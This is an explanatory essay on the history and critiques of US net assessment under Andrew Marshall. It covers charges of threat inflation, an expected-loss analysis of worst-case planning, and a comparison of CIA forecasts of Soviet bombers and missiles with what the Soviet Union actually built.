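# Threat inflation and unfalsifiability: the critique of competitive net assessment, from Soviet missiles to the AI race

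## What net assessment is and where it came from

Net assessment is a way of comparing the military strengths, weaknesses and long-run trends of two rival states. Analysts use it to diagnose the competition between them and leave the choice of policy to others. The United States Department of Defense set up a small Office of Net Assessment (ONA) in 1973, and Andrew Marshall ran it from then until he retired in 2015. Marshall and his staff focused on the Soviet Union during the Cold War and later turned much of their attention to China. Their critics think they made both countries look stronger than they were. People who describe a race between the United States and China to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar complaints.

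The field has no textbook. Skypek (2010), who interviewed past and present members of the office for *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, reports that most people who know the field learned it by apprenticeship. In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) calls it a practice, rather like running a business, that consists of a handful of skills a person can get better at.

### How analysts make an assessment

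The analyst begins by choosing a balance, meaning the forces of two or more sides considered together. A balance can cover a region, such as Central Europe, where NATO faced the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, or a type of force, such as long-range nuclear weapons. Analysts spent much of their effort on those two balances during the Cold War.

An assessor can start by counting divisions and tanks, but Marshall thought the comparison should go further. In 1966 he cited the German attack on France in 1940 as evidence that equal forces do not produce a stalemate. Skypek adds that the Germans had fewer troops and tanks overall and won because they had worked out a new way of using them. So the assessor also looks at doctrine (how a force intends to fight), training, leadership, supply and the economy's capacity to support a war.

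Skypek uses two invented countries to show how the parts of a net assessment fit together. Green buys new combat aircraft for ten years but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows quickly and it buys the munitions, which suddenly puts its neighbour Orange, which has nothing comparable, well behind in the air. An assessor who had followed Green's purchases throughout would have had some warning. The assessor would also check whether Green's air force had moved from a defensive doctrine to an offensive one. Orange still has the better army and navy. Practitioners call such differences asymmetries, and finding them is a large part of the job.

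Time matters because small changes add up. In 2006, Bracken gave the example of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan. There were more than 800 by then and almost none twenty years earlier, though the number had changed little from one year to the next.

The assessor must also judge how the rival sees the balance. Marshall warned in 1982 that Soviet planners probably assumed different scenarios and used different measures than Americans did, so their answers might differ substantially. The usual mistake is mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as the analyst does. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the early Cold War. Analysts at RAND, a think tank that worked mainly for the US Air Force, expected the Soviet Union to do the sensible thing and move its bomber bases deep into the interior, along the Trans-Siberian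 Railway, where they would be hard to hit. They gave too little weight to habit and to the runways the Soviet air force already had near its borders.

Finally, analysts project the trends twenty or twenty-five years ahead and explore several possible futures, often through war games. A Red team plays the rival, a Blue team plays the United States, and a third team referees.

Net assessment relies heavily on the assessor's judgment. Skypek acknowledges that assessors have wide discretion over both the questions and the methods. The data are often imprecise or out of date, and the armed services are reluctant to give a civilian office evidence of their own weaknesses. Two competent analysts could study the same balance and reach different conclusions, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

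### Estimates, war plans and forecasts

An intelligence estimate describes only the rival. The best-known American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question such as how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in a future year. A net assessment compares the rival with the United States. Bracken likens the word "net" to net profit. The assessor sets Blue (the American side) against Red (the rival), as a firm subtracts its costs from its revenue.

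Bracken argues that it took a special office to compare the two sides because large organisations divide problems among departments, and nobody reliably puts the parts back together. In the 1950s the Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States. A very small number of intelligence officials knew this and could not talk about it. RAND's analysts did not know it, so their studies overstated Soviet striking power, and readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Critics later accused net assessment of exaggerating threats, but one of its standard founding stories is about an exaggerated threat that a proper comparison would have caught.

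*Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014) observes that many officers use "net assessment" to mean an analysis of how a major campaign or war would probably turn out. This is close to a war plan, which sets out what a country's own forces are to do if fighting starts. Washington had a body for such analysis long before Marshall's office existed. In January 1953 President Truman set up a subcommittee of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, to work out what a Soviet nuclear attack could do to the United States. It reported every year and looked at most two years ahead. After its report of January 1956, President Eisenhower wrote in his diary that an attack would bring near-total economic collapse and leave something like 65 percent of the population needing medical care. Robert McNamara, the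 secretary of defence, abolished the subcommittee in 1964 after judging its last report an inadequate basis for planning. Marshall instead studied the state of a rivalry over decades, ideally without a war.

The line between a net assessment and a forecast is harder to draw. Practitioners describe several plausible futures without committing to any of them. But *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a biography of Marshall up to the founding of the office, reports that in 1971 he wanted worthwhile forecasts of where the two sides might be in five to ten years. A trend extended by twenty years is also a sort of prediction, even if its author calls it a scenario.

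### Marshall's papers of 1972

Marshall had joined RAND in 1949 with a master's degree in economics. By the 1960s his main interest was how organisations behave. In 1963 he and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, concluded that Soviet forces were shaped by a bureaucracy in which each branch of the military tried to keep its share of the budget, rather than by a plan from a few men at the top. This idea runs through everything Marshall wrote afterwards. If a rival is a collection of offices with habits, it has waste and blind spots that an analyst can look for.

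Marshall's RAND report of April 1972, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, applied the idea to strategy. According to Schutte, Marshall argued that the strategic arms competition between the United States and the Soviet Union would continue. American arms-control policy concentrated on keeping the arms race stable, and Marshall proposed asking separately how well the United States was doing in it. He thought the country might be making the competition too expensive for itself. Analysis by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suggested that the Soviet Union had raised its defence budget without raising its defence burden, the share of a country's economic output that goes to its military. If that continued, the Soviet Union would eventually pull ahead. Marshall also argued that the United States was spending heavily against unlikely contingencies and doing little to make competing harder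 for the Soviet Union. He wanted it to find out where it had an advantage, move the competition into those areas and impose costs on the other side. To do that, it had to keep checking where it stood, and Marshall listed better methods of net assessment among the research tasks.

The National Interest's reviewer highlights Marshall's view that the competition was "for planning purposes, endless". The qualifier is fair, since it marks endlessness as a working assumption. But an analyst who starts from that assumption will mostly look for signs of who is ahead, and may be slow to notice signs that the contest is winding down. Skypek says net assessors in general regard relations between states as competitive by nature. The LessWrong essay takes a milder view, in which the same comparisons can also show rivals where to cooperate, or how to avoid competing at all.

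By the time the report came out, Marshall was moving to Washington to run a small Net Assessment Group on the NSC staff under Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. There he wrote several memoranda on what the new kind of analysis should be. In *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments* he described a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, detailed enough to cover training, logistics and how each side buys its equipment. "The use of net assessment is intended to be diagnostic," he wrote. In another memorandum, which Schutte dates to April 1972 and Skypek to April 1973, he listed the questions a diagnosis should answer: whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is growing or shrinking, and what is causing it. Marshall wanted the office to answer these questions without recommending action.

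One reason for this diagnostic stance was Marshall's dislike of systems analysis, the quantitative method that McNamara's staff had made standard in the Pentagon. A systems analyst took a job as given, such as destroying a certain set of targets, and worked out the cheapest way to do it. Marshall thought this encouraged people to ask the wrong question, and that somebody needed to establish what the problem was before anyone compared the costs of solutions. He was also modest about the tools, and expected the early assessments to be "crude, tentative, and controversial" because the methods barely existed and the data were poor. The stance probably made bureaucratic sense too, since Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected to civilians assessing military matters at all, and recommendations would have threatened him more than a diagnosis.

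Marshall also made a complaint much like the one critics now make about him. In August 1973 he wrote to his friend James Schlesinger, the new secretary of defence, that "analysis has been excessively worst-case, even when it nominally is not so." He explained that when American analysts did not know something about an opponent, they assumed the opponent had no difficulties in that area. He wanted net assessment to use the most accurate picture of Soviet forces available, including their difficulties.

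### The office

The office had a slow start. In November 1971 Nixon, unhappy with the intelligence he was getting, ordered the creation of the group that Marshall came to lead. Melvin Laird, then secretary of defence, saw this as Kissinger gathering power. The following month Laird created a rival post inside the Pentagon, director of net assessment, and left it empty. More than a year later, in a memorandum of 7 March 1973, Marshall advised Kissinger to drop the whole effort if they could not make a proper beginning within a couple of months. The memorandum is in the declassified file on Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973).

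Laird had left office by then, and Kissinger asked for a definition of the process that same month. In June he announced the president's approval in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*; the paper behind it again gave diagnosis as the primary role. On 1 September, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first assessment and called for a comparison of what the two countries paid to produce, maintain and operate similar forces. Schlesinger then persuaded Marshall to bring the work to the Pentagon, where Marshall took up the post Laird had left unfilled on 18 October 1973.

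ONA never grew large. CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a Washington think tank's defence of the office, says it had about a dozen staff and roughly $20 million a year for research, some of which went to outside contractors. It sent its findings straight to the department's leaders, so its influence depended on who they were. Skypek's interviews and correspondence suggest that it had the most influence under Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defence, and Donald Rumsfeld, and the least under William Cohen and Caspar Weinberger. Weinberger was secretary during most of the Reagan military build-up, which makes it harder to credit or blame the office for that build-up.

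On 13 March 2025 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed. His memorandum reassigned the staff and cancelled the contracts, but it also called for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office around his priorities (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*). A month earlier Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing critic, had written to him alleging financial waste there. The department restored the office in reduced form in October 2025. Outsiders also make net assessments. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, has published one on the strategic forces of the United States, China and Russia from 2025 to 2040.

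### The charges

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. An honest mistake is not threat inflation. RAND's analysts overrated the Soviet bombers because nobody had told them about the engines, but their estimate was reasonable given the evidence they had. A critic who alleges threat inflation therefore has to show more than that an estimate was wrong.

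One sign of threat inflation is a run of unrelated worst-case claims. Suppose an analyst makes five separate estimates about a rival, and honest errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that all five are too high is one in 32. When that happens, either the estimates share a hidden source of error or something besides the evidence is influencing them. Another sign is a double standard, where analysts accept alarming reports on thin evidence but question reassuring ones closely. A third is circular logic, as when an analyst argues that a rival must be hiding weapons because its aims are aggressive, and that its aims must be aggressive because it is hiding weapons.

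A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The claim that a rival will have 500 bombers in ten years is falsifiable, but the claim that it is preparing for a long struggle is nearly unfalsifiable, because either a build-up or a pause would be consistent with it.

Critics make three charges against net assessment and related threat analysis. The first is that it overstated the power of the Soviet Union and later of China. Their usual Soviet examples are the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that did not exist, and Team B, a panel of outside experts that in 1976 wrote a more alarming alternative to the official estimate of Soviet aims. The second is that it can't be tested, because its diagnoses contain no firm predictions and usually stay secret. The National Interest's reviewer suspects that Marshall's approach lasted so long because it was "oracular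 and nebulous". The third is that it serves people who want larger military budgets, including some whom the office paid.

Many Americans now describe a race with China to advanced AI in which the winner gains lasting dominance. We can ask whether this account has the same faults, and whether telling it helps bring the race about.

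## The critics' case and the defenders' case

Much of the public argument about Marshall's office concerns one book, *The Last Warrior*, an admiring history of his ideas that came out as he retired. Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who wrote it, had both served on his staff. Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, reviewed it for The National Interest in December 2014 and used the review to make the case against Marshall. Krepinevich and Watts concede that they are not impartial, and another reviewer, in Strategic Study India's *The Last Warrior* (2015), found that this made their arguments hard to take at face value. Most people who know the office's work well have worked for it or taken its money, while its critics have read very little of what it wrote.

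### The critics

Desch first criticizes Marshall for committing himself to so little. Krepinevich and Watts themselves admit that net assessment offers more diagnosis than prescription. They recall that Marshall once told Donald Rumsfeld to think of the contest with the Soviet Union as a game of chess, but never told him what moves to make. In 1999, after almost twenty years of studying how new technology would change war, Marshall wrote that analysts still lacked adequate models of information warfare. Desch considers this hedging, though it could also be read as candour.

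The reviewer in Strategic Study India also had trouble finding a method. Krepinevich and Watts treat a 1972 memorandum as Marshall's definitive statement of what net assessment is. In it he asks for work that is "careful" and "comprehensive", and the reviewer points out that these words would apply equally well to work in unrelated fields. Marshall never showed the memorandum to his staff, and it turned up in a binder in his office three decades later. Many people defined net assessment simply as "what Andy Marshall does", as even an admiring article in Foreign Affairs (2019) concedes.

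The vagueness would matter less if outsiders could read the results. By Desch's count, the office had produced about 25 net assessments, and the government had declassified one of them by the end of 2014, a 1992 report on what Soviet writers called the Military Technical Revolution. Desch also looked for signs of Marshall's influence in the memoirs of all the defence secretaries he had served, and found two mentions of him, one of them perfunctory. He wanted a systematic review of the secret work, which would strengthen Marshall's case if it found merit. If it found none, Desch thought the office should perhaps close.

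Desch also thinks that Marshall had a policy all along, despite saying that his work was diagnosis. In Desch's view, Marshall wanted the United States to prepare for a long rivalry and be ready to win it by force. His main evidence is that Marshall, in 1972, called the arms competition "for planning purposes, endless". He adds that Marshall favoured counterforce, the strategy of aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's nuclear weapons, and the forces needed to fight and win a nuclear war. Marshall also contributed to Team B. Marshall's 1972 report gives Desch some support. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of the report's summary, urges the United States to be a strong competitor. That is policy advice, but Marshall wrote the report at RAND, before he ran an office that was meant to limit itself to diagnosis.

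Desch goes back further, to the missile gap. Through his colleague Joseph Loftus, Marshall saw intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces that other RAND analysts could not see, and Desch argues that he should have known from it that the gap was a myth. Yet Marshall apparently failed to persuade the Gaither Committee, which he advised and which helped spread the alarm. He then worked in his spare time for John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign, and Kennedy won in 1960 partly by telling voters that the country had fallen behind. Desch reasonably infers what Marshall believed from the intelligence he had access to, but that doesn't show what Marshall told the committee or the campaign.

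Desch accuses Marshall of inconsistency. He asks why Marshall attributed Soviet weapons programmes to competing bureaucracies but also treated the programmes as evidence of malign intentions. He also says Marshall changed his mind, when it suited him, about whether rivals react to each other's weapons. Separately, he thinks Marshall was so preoccupied with high technology and China in the 1990s that he ignored terrorism until 11 September 2001.

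Barry Posen, who directed the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the futures the office chose to study. In The Washington Post's *U.S. model for a future war fans tensions with China* (2012), he repeated an old joke that the office should be called the Office of Threat Inflation. He complained that its people went well beyond exploring worst cases and convinced others to "act as if the worst cases are inevitable." The office had paid for more than two dozen war games about China, set twenty years ahead, in which Chinese missiles sank American carriers and wrecked American air bases. Jonathan Pollack of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked what imaginable situation would lead China to launch such an attack. The players had passed over that question and concentrated on how American forces would survive the first salvo. A general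 can learn a good deal about runways and shelters from such a game, but not how likely the attack is, because the designers assumed it would happen.

Marshall told The Washington Post that it was the Pentagon's job to ponder worst cases. "We tend to look at not very happy futures," he said. Forty years earlier he had complained to Schlesinger that American analysis focused too much on worst cases. The two views are consistent as long as everyone who sees a worst case recognizes it as one, but Posen thought that they did not.

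The complaint has also come from China. Zhang Lu, of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, reviewed Krepinevich and Watts in *推动美国国防战略调整的幕后之手* (2018), roughly "the hidden hand behind changes in American defence strategy". Zhang thought net assessment was worth learning from but found it ideologically slanted and somewhat prone to exaggerating risk. A Chinese military scholar has obvious reasons to say that Americans exaggerate the Chinese threat, but self-interest is less able to explain why Zhang recommended learning from the method.

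Much of this evidence shows that Marshall was a hawk, but it doesn't show that he inflated the threat, since a hawk can describe a rival accurately and still want to outspend it. Desch's points about nuclear strategy concern what Marshall wanted the United States to do, not whether he overstated Soviet strength.

In a declassified memorandum in the files of the Department of Defense (1974), Marshall commented on a naval net assessment that somebody had sent him. He sympathised with its aim and thought its message "essentially correct", but he found its measures rather crude and thought anyone moderately sophisticated could partly discredit them. Critics can point out that he accepted the conclusion before he had a sound measurement to support it, while defenders can reply that he told the writer about these weaknesses in detail and asked for a meeting. Both readings are fair, and because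 only one assessment in 25 is public, it is hard to know which was typical.

### The defenders

Marshall's best-known defenders are mostly his former staff and collaborators. Eliot Cohen, once his military assistant, defined net assessment as the appraisal of military balances. Stephen Rosen, once a civilian assistant, defined it as the analysis of how national security establishments interact in peace and war. Skypek, who quotes both, adds that a good assessment must examine one's own weaknesses dispassionately. Neither definition requires an analyst to assume that the rival is ahead.

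Desch sees net assessors' reluctance to recommend a strategy as evasion, but defenders see it as central to net assessment. Bracken says that net assessors rarely recommend a strategy because choosing one is the policymaker's job. Separating the two jobs also has a practical reason, since an analyst who has recommended a bomber has a stake in the threat that justifies it and will find it awkward to report next year that the threat has shrunk.

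Marshall refused to predict because, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019), he thought predictions were a dangerous foundation for national security. Too many had failed, before both world wars and throughout the Cold War. He wanted officials to consider a wider range of possible events. The Washington Free Beacon, in a sympathetic review of the Krepinevich and Watts book, interprets the word "endless" similarly. Marshall expected a long struggle, and static counts of each side's weapons revealed very little about how it would go.

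Bracken also argues that large organisations often have no estimate at all on important questions. In the 1970s he attended a Pentagon briefing where the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn announced that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn explained that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days the week before, and that this was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it. On this view, an office is useful if it finds neglected questions, even if its answers are rough. Krepinevich gives a later example in the article that CNAS carried. In 2016 the office studied what would happen if a war with China or Russia dragged on. It warned that munitions stocks were thin and that industry could not quickly make more, but officials did not act. Krepinevich argues that, as a result,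 the United States was much less prepared than it could have been when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine six years later.

The defenders' own examples suggest that the line between diagnosis and advice is less firm than they claim. The study of long wars included a call for large stockpiles. Krepinevich also credits the office with "Archipelagic Defense", a concept for defending the chain of islands from Japan to Indonesia, and with helping to save the B-1 bomber. These are recommendations, or close to it. Either the office prescribed more than it professed to, or its admirers are crediting it with other people's decisions. Desch's case has a similar difficulty, because he complains both that Marshall offered no concrete advice and that he pushed a consistent policy. Both can be true only if Marshall promoted the policy indirectly, for example by choosing which questions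 to study, which futures to play out or which scholars to support.

The defenders reply to the charge of exaggeration that Marshall spent much of his career attacking exaggerated estimates. According to Desch, Krepinevich and Watts say that he recognised early how weak the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces were and challenged the "exaggerated threat" in the intelligence agencies' worst-case assessments. He sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés, who described deep ethnic divisions in the Red Army and serious demographic problems. He also understood that Soviet leaders were pessimistic about the nuclear balance.

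This fits what Marshall said about method. In a conversation excerpted on the reading site Bookmate, he complained that the Pentagon justified its spending as an answer to Soviet spending, so American planners responded to Soviet strengths, which they presented as threats, and ignored Soviet weaknesses. Air University Press' *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, a review of a book of essays edited by Thomas Mahnken, gives a small example of Marshall looking for a weakness. He and a colleague at RAND guessed that one difference between American and Soviet forces existed because Soviet leaders did not trust their own pilots.

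Reuben Johnson, a defence journalist who had done consulting work for the office, answered Posen's joke directly in his Washington Examiner article *Hear No Evil*. In the 1990s he told Marshall about talk in Moscow of a three-way alliance between Russia, Iran and either India or China. Marshall laughed and described it as three crippled nations pulling together. When China sent its first aircraft carrier to sea, a refitted Soviet hull that was likely to be expensive for years, Marshall said he was glad to see it. He also told Johnson that his office was about the only one in the government studying whether China might collapse and break into several powers.

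Johnson's stories are good evidence that Marshall did not see every foreign weapon as a threat. They are weaker evidence about his office's reports, since Marshall risked nothing by making a remark to a visitor. The public debate over Europe points the other way. In the late 1980s Cohen, a former assistant and one of Marshall's best-known protégés, argued against Posen, John Mearsheimer and other optimists who thought that NATO could defend itself against the Warsaw Pact. That is odd if Marshall thought Warsaw Pact forces were weak. Desch thinks that the easy American victory over Iraq in 1991 showed the optimists were right, though Iraq's army was much weaker than the Soviet one. But Cohen may have objected to the optimists' methods more than to their conclusion, and what he published in a journal isn't necessarily what Marshall told the secretary of defence.

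### A heavy defence burden, read two ways

Krepinevich and Watts suggest that Marshall's work on the Soviet defence burden may have been his most important contribution to American strategy in the last decade of the Cold War. When the office opened, the CIA believed that the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and that both countries gave roughly six percent of output to the military, which implied that the Soviet military budget was about half the American one. The dispute began because the Soviet Union was nonetheless fielding and modernising a much larger force. Cheap conscripts could explain some of this, but if the CIA's figures were right, Soviet managers were getting far more out of their money than the Pentagon was.

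According to Krepinevich's article for CNAS, Marshall doubted that the Soviets were "miracle makers". He thought it more likely that the CIA had underestimated the share of the Soviet economy spent on the military, and that the country was straining to pay for its forces. The CIA later raised its estimate to between 16 and 18 percent, and Marshall's own estimate was even higher.

Whether a higher estimate of a country's military burden should cause alarm depends on what changed. Suppose analysts put the country's output at 1,000 and its military spending at 60, a burden of six percent. They could raise that estimate to 15 percent by finding either that the forces really cost 150 or that the economy produces only 400. In the second case, the country has the same army as they had believed, but only 340 left for factories, housing and food instead of 940. Even in the first case, if the analysts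 had already counted the tanks correctly, the country has the same number of tanks at a higher cost.

A heavy military spending burden is mainly evidence of weakness. The alarming reading is that a government that takes so much from its own people to pay for arms must want them badly, and may intend to use them before the strain becomes too great. Both readings can be true, since a country can be dangerous this decade and exhausted in the next.

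Krepinevich says that Marshall's finding pointed to Soviet weakness, which meant that time was on America's side and Washington did not need to negotiate as if it were losing. This matches Marshall's reasoning in 1972, when a low Soviet defense burden worried him and a high one reassured him. On this question, then, Marshall's level of alarm depended on the evidence.

Desch is not persuaded. He says that Marshall consistently believed the Soviets used their resources more efficiently than the Americans, but that fits Marshall's views in 1972 better than his views when he disputed the CIA's figures. Desch also cites a 1991 letter in which Marshall told a senior CIA official that the agency's estimates of Soviet defence programmes had been "the major foundation" for one of his office's reports. He concludes that Marshall was happy to use the CIA's numbers when they suited him. That seems a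 little harsh, since Marshall wrote that the report was useful for broad trends, and figures can be consistently too low and still show which way spending is moving.

Desch's better question is why Marshall felt such urgency about competing with the Soviet Union, despite the costs and risks of an arms race, if he knew that its economy was in deep trouble.

A defender would answer with the example of the B-1 bomber. President Carter cancelled it in 1977, partly because the United States already had missiles that could do the bomber's job. According to Krepinevich, the office pointed out that Soviet leaders were obsessed with attack from the air. They had more than 37,000 miles of border to guard, had a separate military service to guard it, and habitually spent more on air defence than on nuclear forces. A new American bomber would encourage them to keep spending heavily on air defence. President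 Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, partly because of this analysis. American analysts later calculated that the Soviet Union had spent around ten times as much on air defence as the United States had spent on bombers.

That ratio is less impressive than it looks. The Soviet Union already had its air defence service and its habits before anyone revived the B-1. To know what the bomber achieved, we would need to know how much less Moscow would have spent without it, and Krepinevich gives no such figure. The logic also lets officials justify the same bomber whether they think the rival is strong and want to keep up, or think it is weak and want to wear it down. Officials who give the second reason haven't inflated any threat, but a critic can fairly object that, in this case, the diagnosis of the rival made no difference to what the United States bought.

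### The insurance argument

Marshall's reply to Posen, that the Pentagon should ponder worst cases, implies that it is better to err on the side of alarm, much as a householder insures against a fire that will probably never happen. A country that prepares for an attack that never comes wastes money, but one that fails to prepare for an attack that does come may lose a war. Bracken mentions the British governments of the 1930s that would not acknowledge the danger from Hitler. Each small decision seemed reasonable at the time, but together they led to disaster.

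The argument is sound up to a point, and a little algebra shows where the point is. Call the probability that the threat is real p. Call the cost of preparing for a threat that turns out not to exist C_over, for overreaction. Call the cost of being caught unprepared C_under, after subtracting what the preparations would have cost. If the country prepares, it loses C_over whenever the threat is unreal, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_over. If it does not prepare, its expected loss is p × C_under. Preparing is the better choice when the second number is larger than the first, which works out as:

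p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Suppose that overreacting causes a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared causes a loss of 10. Preparing then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1/11, or about nine percent. A threat with a 20 percent chance of being real is well worth preparing for, even though it is four times as likely to be imaginary, because the expected loss is 0.8 from preparing and 2 from doing nothing.

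This also means that a sensible government will often prepare for things that don't happen. If it faces twenty separate threats, each with a ten percent chance of being real, about two will be real. Preparing for all twenty wastes 18 units on the threats that aren't real, while preparing for none loses 20 units to the two that are. Preparing for all of them is therefore slightly better, even though the government will be wrong about nine times in ten. A critic who lists the threats that never materialised hasn't yet shown that anyone made a mistake.

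But the result depends on the two costs, and the defenders tend to assume that the cost of overreaction is low. Sometimes it is high. An internal assessment for the Marine Corps, obtained by The Washington Post, judged that building a Navy and Air Force around the office's ideas for a war with China would be "preposterously expensive". (The Marines had an interest in the matter, since the money might come from ground forces.) A Chinese colonel warned that his side would have to respond in kind, and an overreaction that sets off an arms race costs more than the weapons. If overreaction costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5/15, or one in three. The threat with a 20 percent chance no longer justifies the preparations, because the expected loss is now 4 from preparing and still 2 from doing nothing. Preparations may also fail to work. If they would prevent only half of the country's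 potential loss, C_under falls to 5, and the threshold with an overreaction cost of 5 is one in two.

People buy fire insurance without believing that their house is about to burn down. Similarly, the insurance argument can justify preparing for an unlikely threat, but it cannot justify telling a president that the threat is likely.

When an analyst leans towards alarm because underestimating a threat does much more harm than overestimating it, the policymaker will allow for the same difference, and it gets counted twice. Suppose a threat has a five percent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 19. That is below both thresholds, so the country should not prepare for it. An analyst who believes that underestimates are ten times as harmful as overestimates might multiply the odds by ten to be safe and report 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 percent. A policymaker who works out the threshold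 correctly and trusts the report will then wrongly prepare, whether the harm of overreaction is 1 or 5, even though both people acted prudently.

An inflated report also makes it harder to choose between responses. An official facing the threat with a 20 percent chance might be able to buy either spare munitions at a cost of 1 or a new class of weapons at a cost of 5. If both would prevent the same loss, the 20 percent figure justifies buying the munitions but not the weapons. A report that puts the chance at 50 percent seems to justify either.

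The defenders hold that analysts should diagnose and leave policy to others. By their own principle, an analyst should report the probability without shading it upwards and let the policymaker weigh the consequences. An analyst who shades it upwards is making part of the policy decision and presenting it as diagnosis.

But the threshold is useless without a value for p, and Marshall disliked giving one. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* notes that threat inflation need not involve lying, and that American leaders often commit it by abusing worst-case scenarios. A war game about a Chinese missile attack makes no claim, true or false, about how likely the attack is. The officials who watch it supply their own estimate, and after a day of watching carriers sink, they may well pick a high one. So Posen's complaint could be true even if every analyst in the office was honest.

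### Where they disagree about the facts

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much risk a country should run to save money, and archival evidence can't settle that. They also disagree about facts, most importantly whether American estimates of rivals tended to be too high. Posen and Desch think they did. Marshall's defenders say that he corrected some high estimates himself and that Washington was slow to recognize China's rise. If overestimates and underestimates turn out to be about equally common, the charge of systematic inflation will be much weaker.

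Critics and defenders also disagree about what the office told the secretaries of defence. Krepinevich describes reports full of Soviet weaknesses, while Desch suspects the reports were pessimistic. Someone with the right clearance could read the 25 or so assessments and count how often the office judged the rival to be weaker than the intelligence agencies did, and how often stronger.

It is also unclear how much the Pentagon's leaders used the office's work. Krepinevich says that its analysis helped to revive the B-1 in 1981, when Caspar Weinberger was secretary of defence. Yet according to Strategic Study India, Krepinevich and Watts report that Marshall met Weinberger only a few times and did little to promote the office's work to him. The analysis may have reached the Pentagon's leaders before Weinberger arrived, or through other people. If it did not reach them, the defenders lose one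 of their best examples of the office's value.

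## Did American estimates overstate Soviet power?

Posen and Desch think that American estimates of rivals were too high. We can check this for the Soviet Union, because the CIA has declassified thousands of its Cold War papers and historians know roughly what the Soviet Union later built.

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former ambassador, compared the National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet forces with the outcomes. He concluded that the Soviet threat "was generally overstated throughout the Cold War", with one large exception in the 1960s. The CIA published his study, and he treats the CIA more kindly than the armed services' intelligence branches, but he cites the estimates by number and date, so anyone can look them up.

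The table compares some of the best-known forecasts with what happened, using Garthoff's figures. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can fly from one superpower to the other. The medium bombers and shorter-range missiles mainly threatened Europe and Asia.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 | About 70 | Too high |
| 1954–57 | About 700 medium bombers by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 | Too low |
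| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | About 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers | Too high |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
| 1960 | 250 medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 by mid-1964 | Too low |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964 | 209 | Too high |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Too low |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 ICBMs by mid-1975 | 1,601 | Too low |
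| 1972 | A new heavy bomber in service by 1978 | 1988 | Too early |
| 1975 | 94 percent of old heavy bombers replaced by 1985 | About 15 percent | Too high |

Six of these forecasts overstated Soviet strength and four understated it, but these are the famous cases, so the tally is weak evidence of a general bias. The size of the errors doesn't settle the question either, because the largest error depends on how it is measured. The December 1957 forecast was too high by a factor of 125, a far larger ratio than for any underestimate. But the 1964 forecast was off by more missiles. The Soviet Union ended up with 671 more than the top of the 1964 range, while in 1961 it had 496 fewer than the 1957 forecast.

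An internal CIA review from 1989, which Garthoff draws on, is a fairer test. It covered 17 new or modernised Soviet weapon systems in the estimates of 1974 to 1986. The agencies had overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated that of one. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance of ten or more overestimates among eleven errors would be 12 in 2,048, or about one in 170, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the overestimates.

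CIA analysts had found part of the reason for the overestimates in 1982. Each forecast looked plausible alone, but to build everything in them the Soviet Union would have had to raise its military spending enormously, which was very unlikely. The analysts knew that the total was too high, but not which programmes Moscow would cut. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed explaining this in a footnote to that year's estimate, but the footnote was left out and the overestimates continued. The overestimates look like an honest mistake until 1982, but they are harder to excuse after that, because the agencies were circulating totals that some of their own analysts knew to be inflated.

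### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s the agencies knew little about Soviet aircraft production, so they guessed how many long-range bombers the Soviet Union would want. They assumed it would want a large fleet able to reach the United States, with tankers to refuel it in flight, although the Soviet air force had no experience of this kind of refuelling. The CIA at first accepted the US Air Force's projections. Then U-2 spy planes brought back information on Soviet aircraft factories. CIA analysts used this to work out what the factories could produce, and by 1958 the bomber gap had disappeared.

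From 1954 until early 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The agencies reacted with what Garthoff considers some panic. They moved the expected date up to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast hundreds of missiles.

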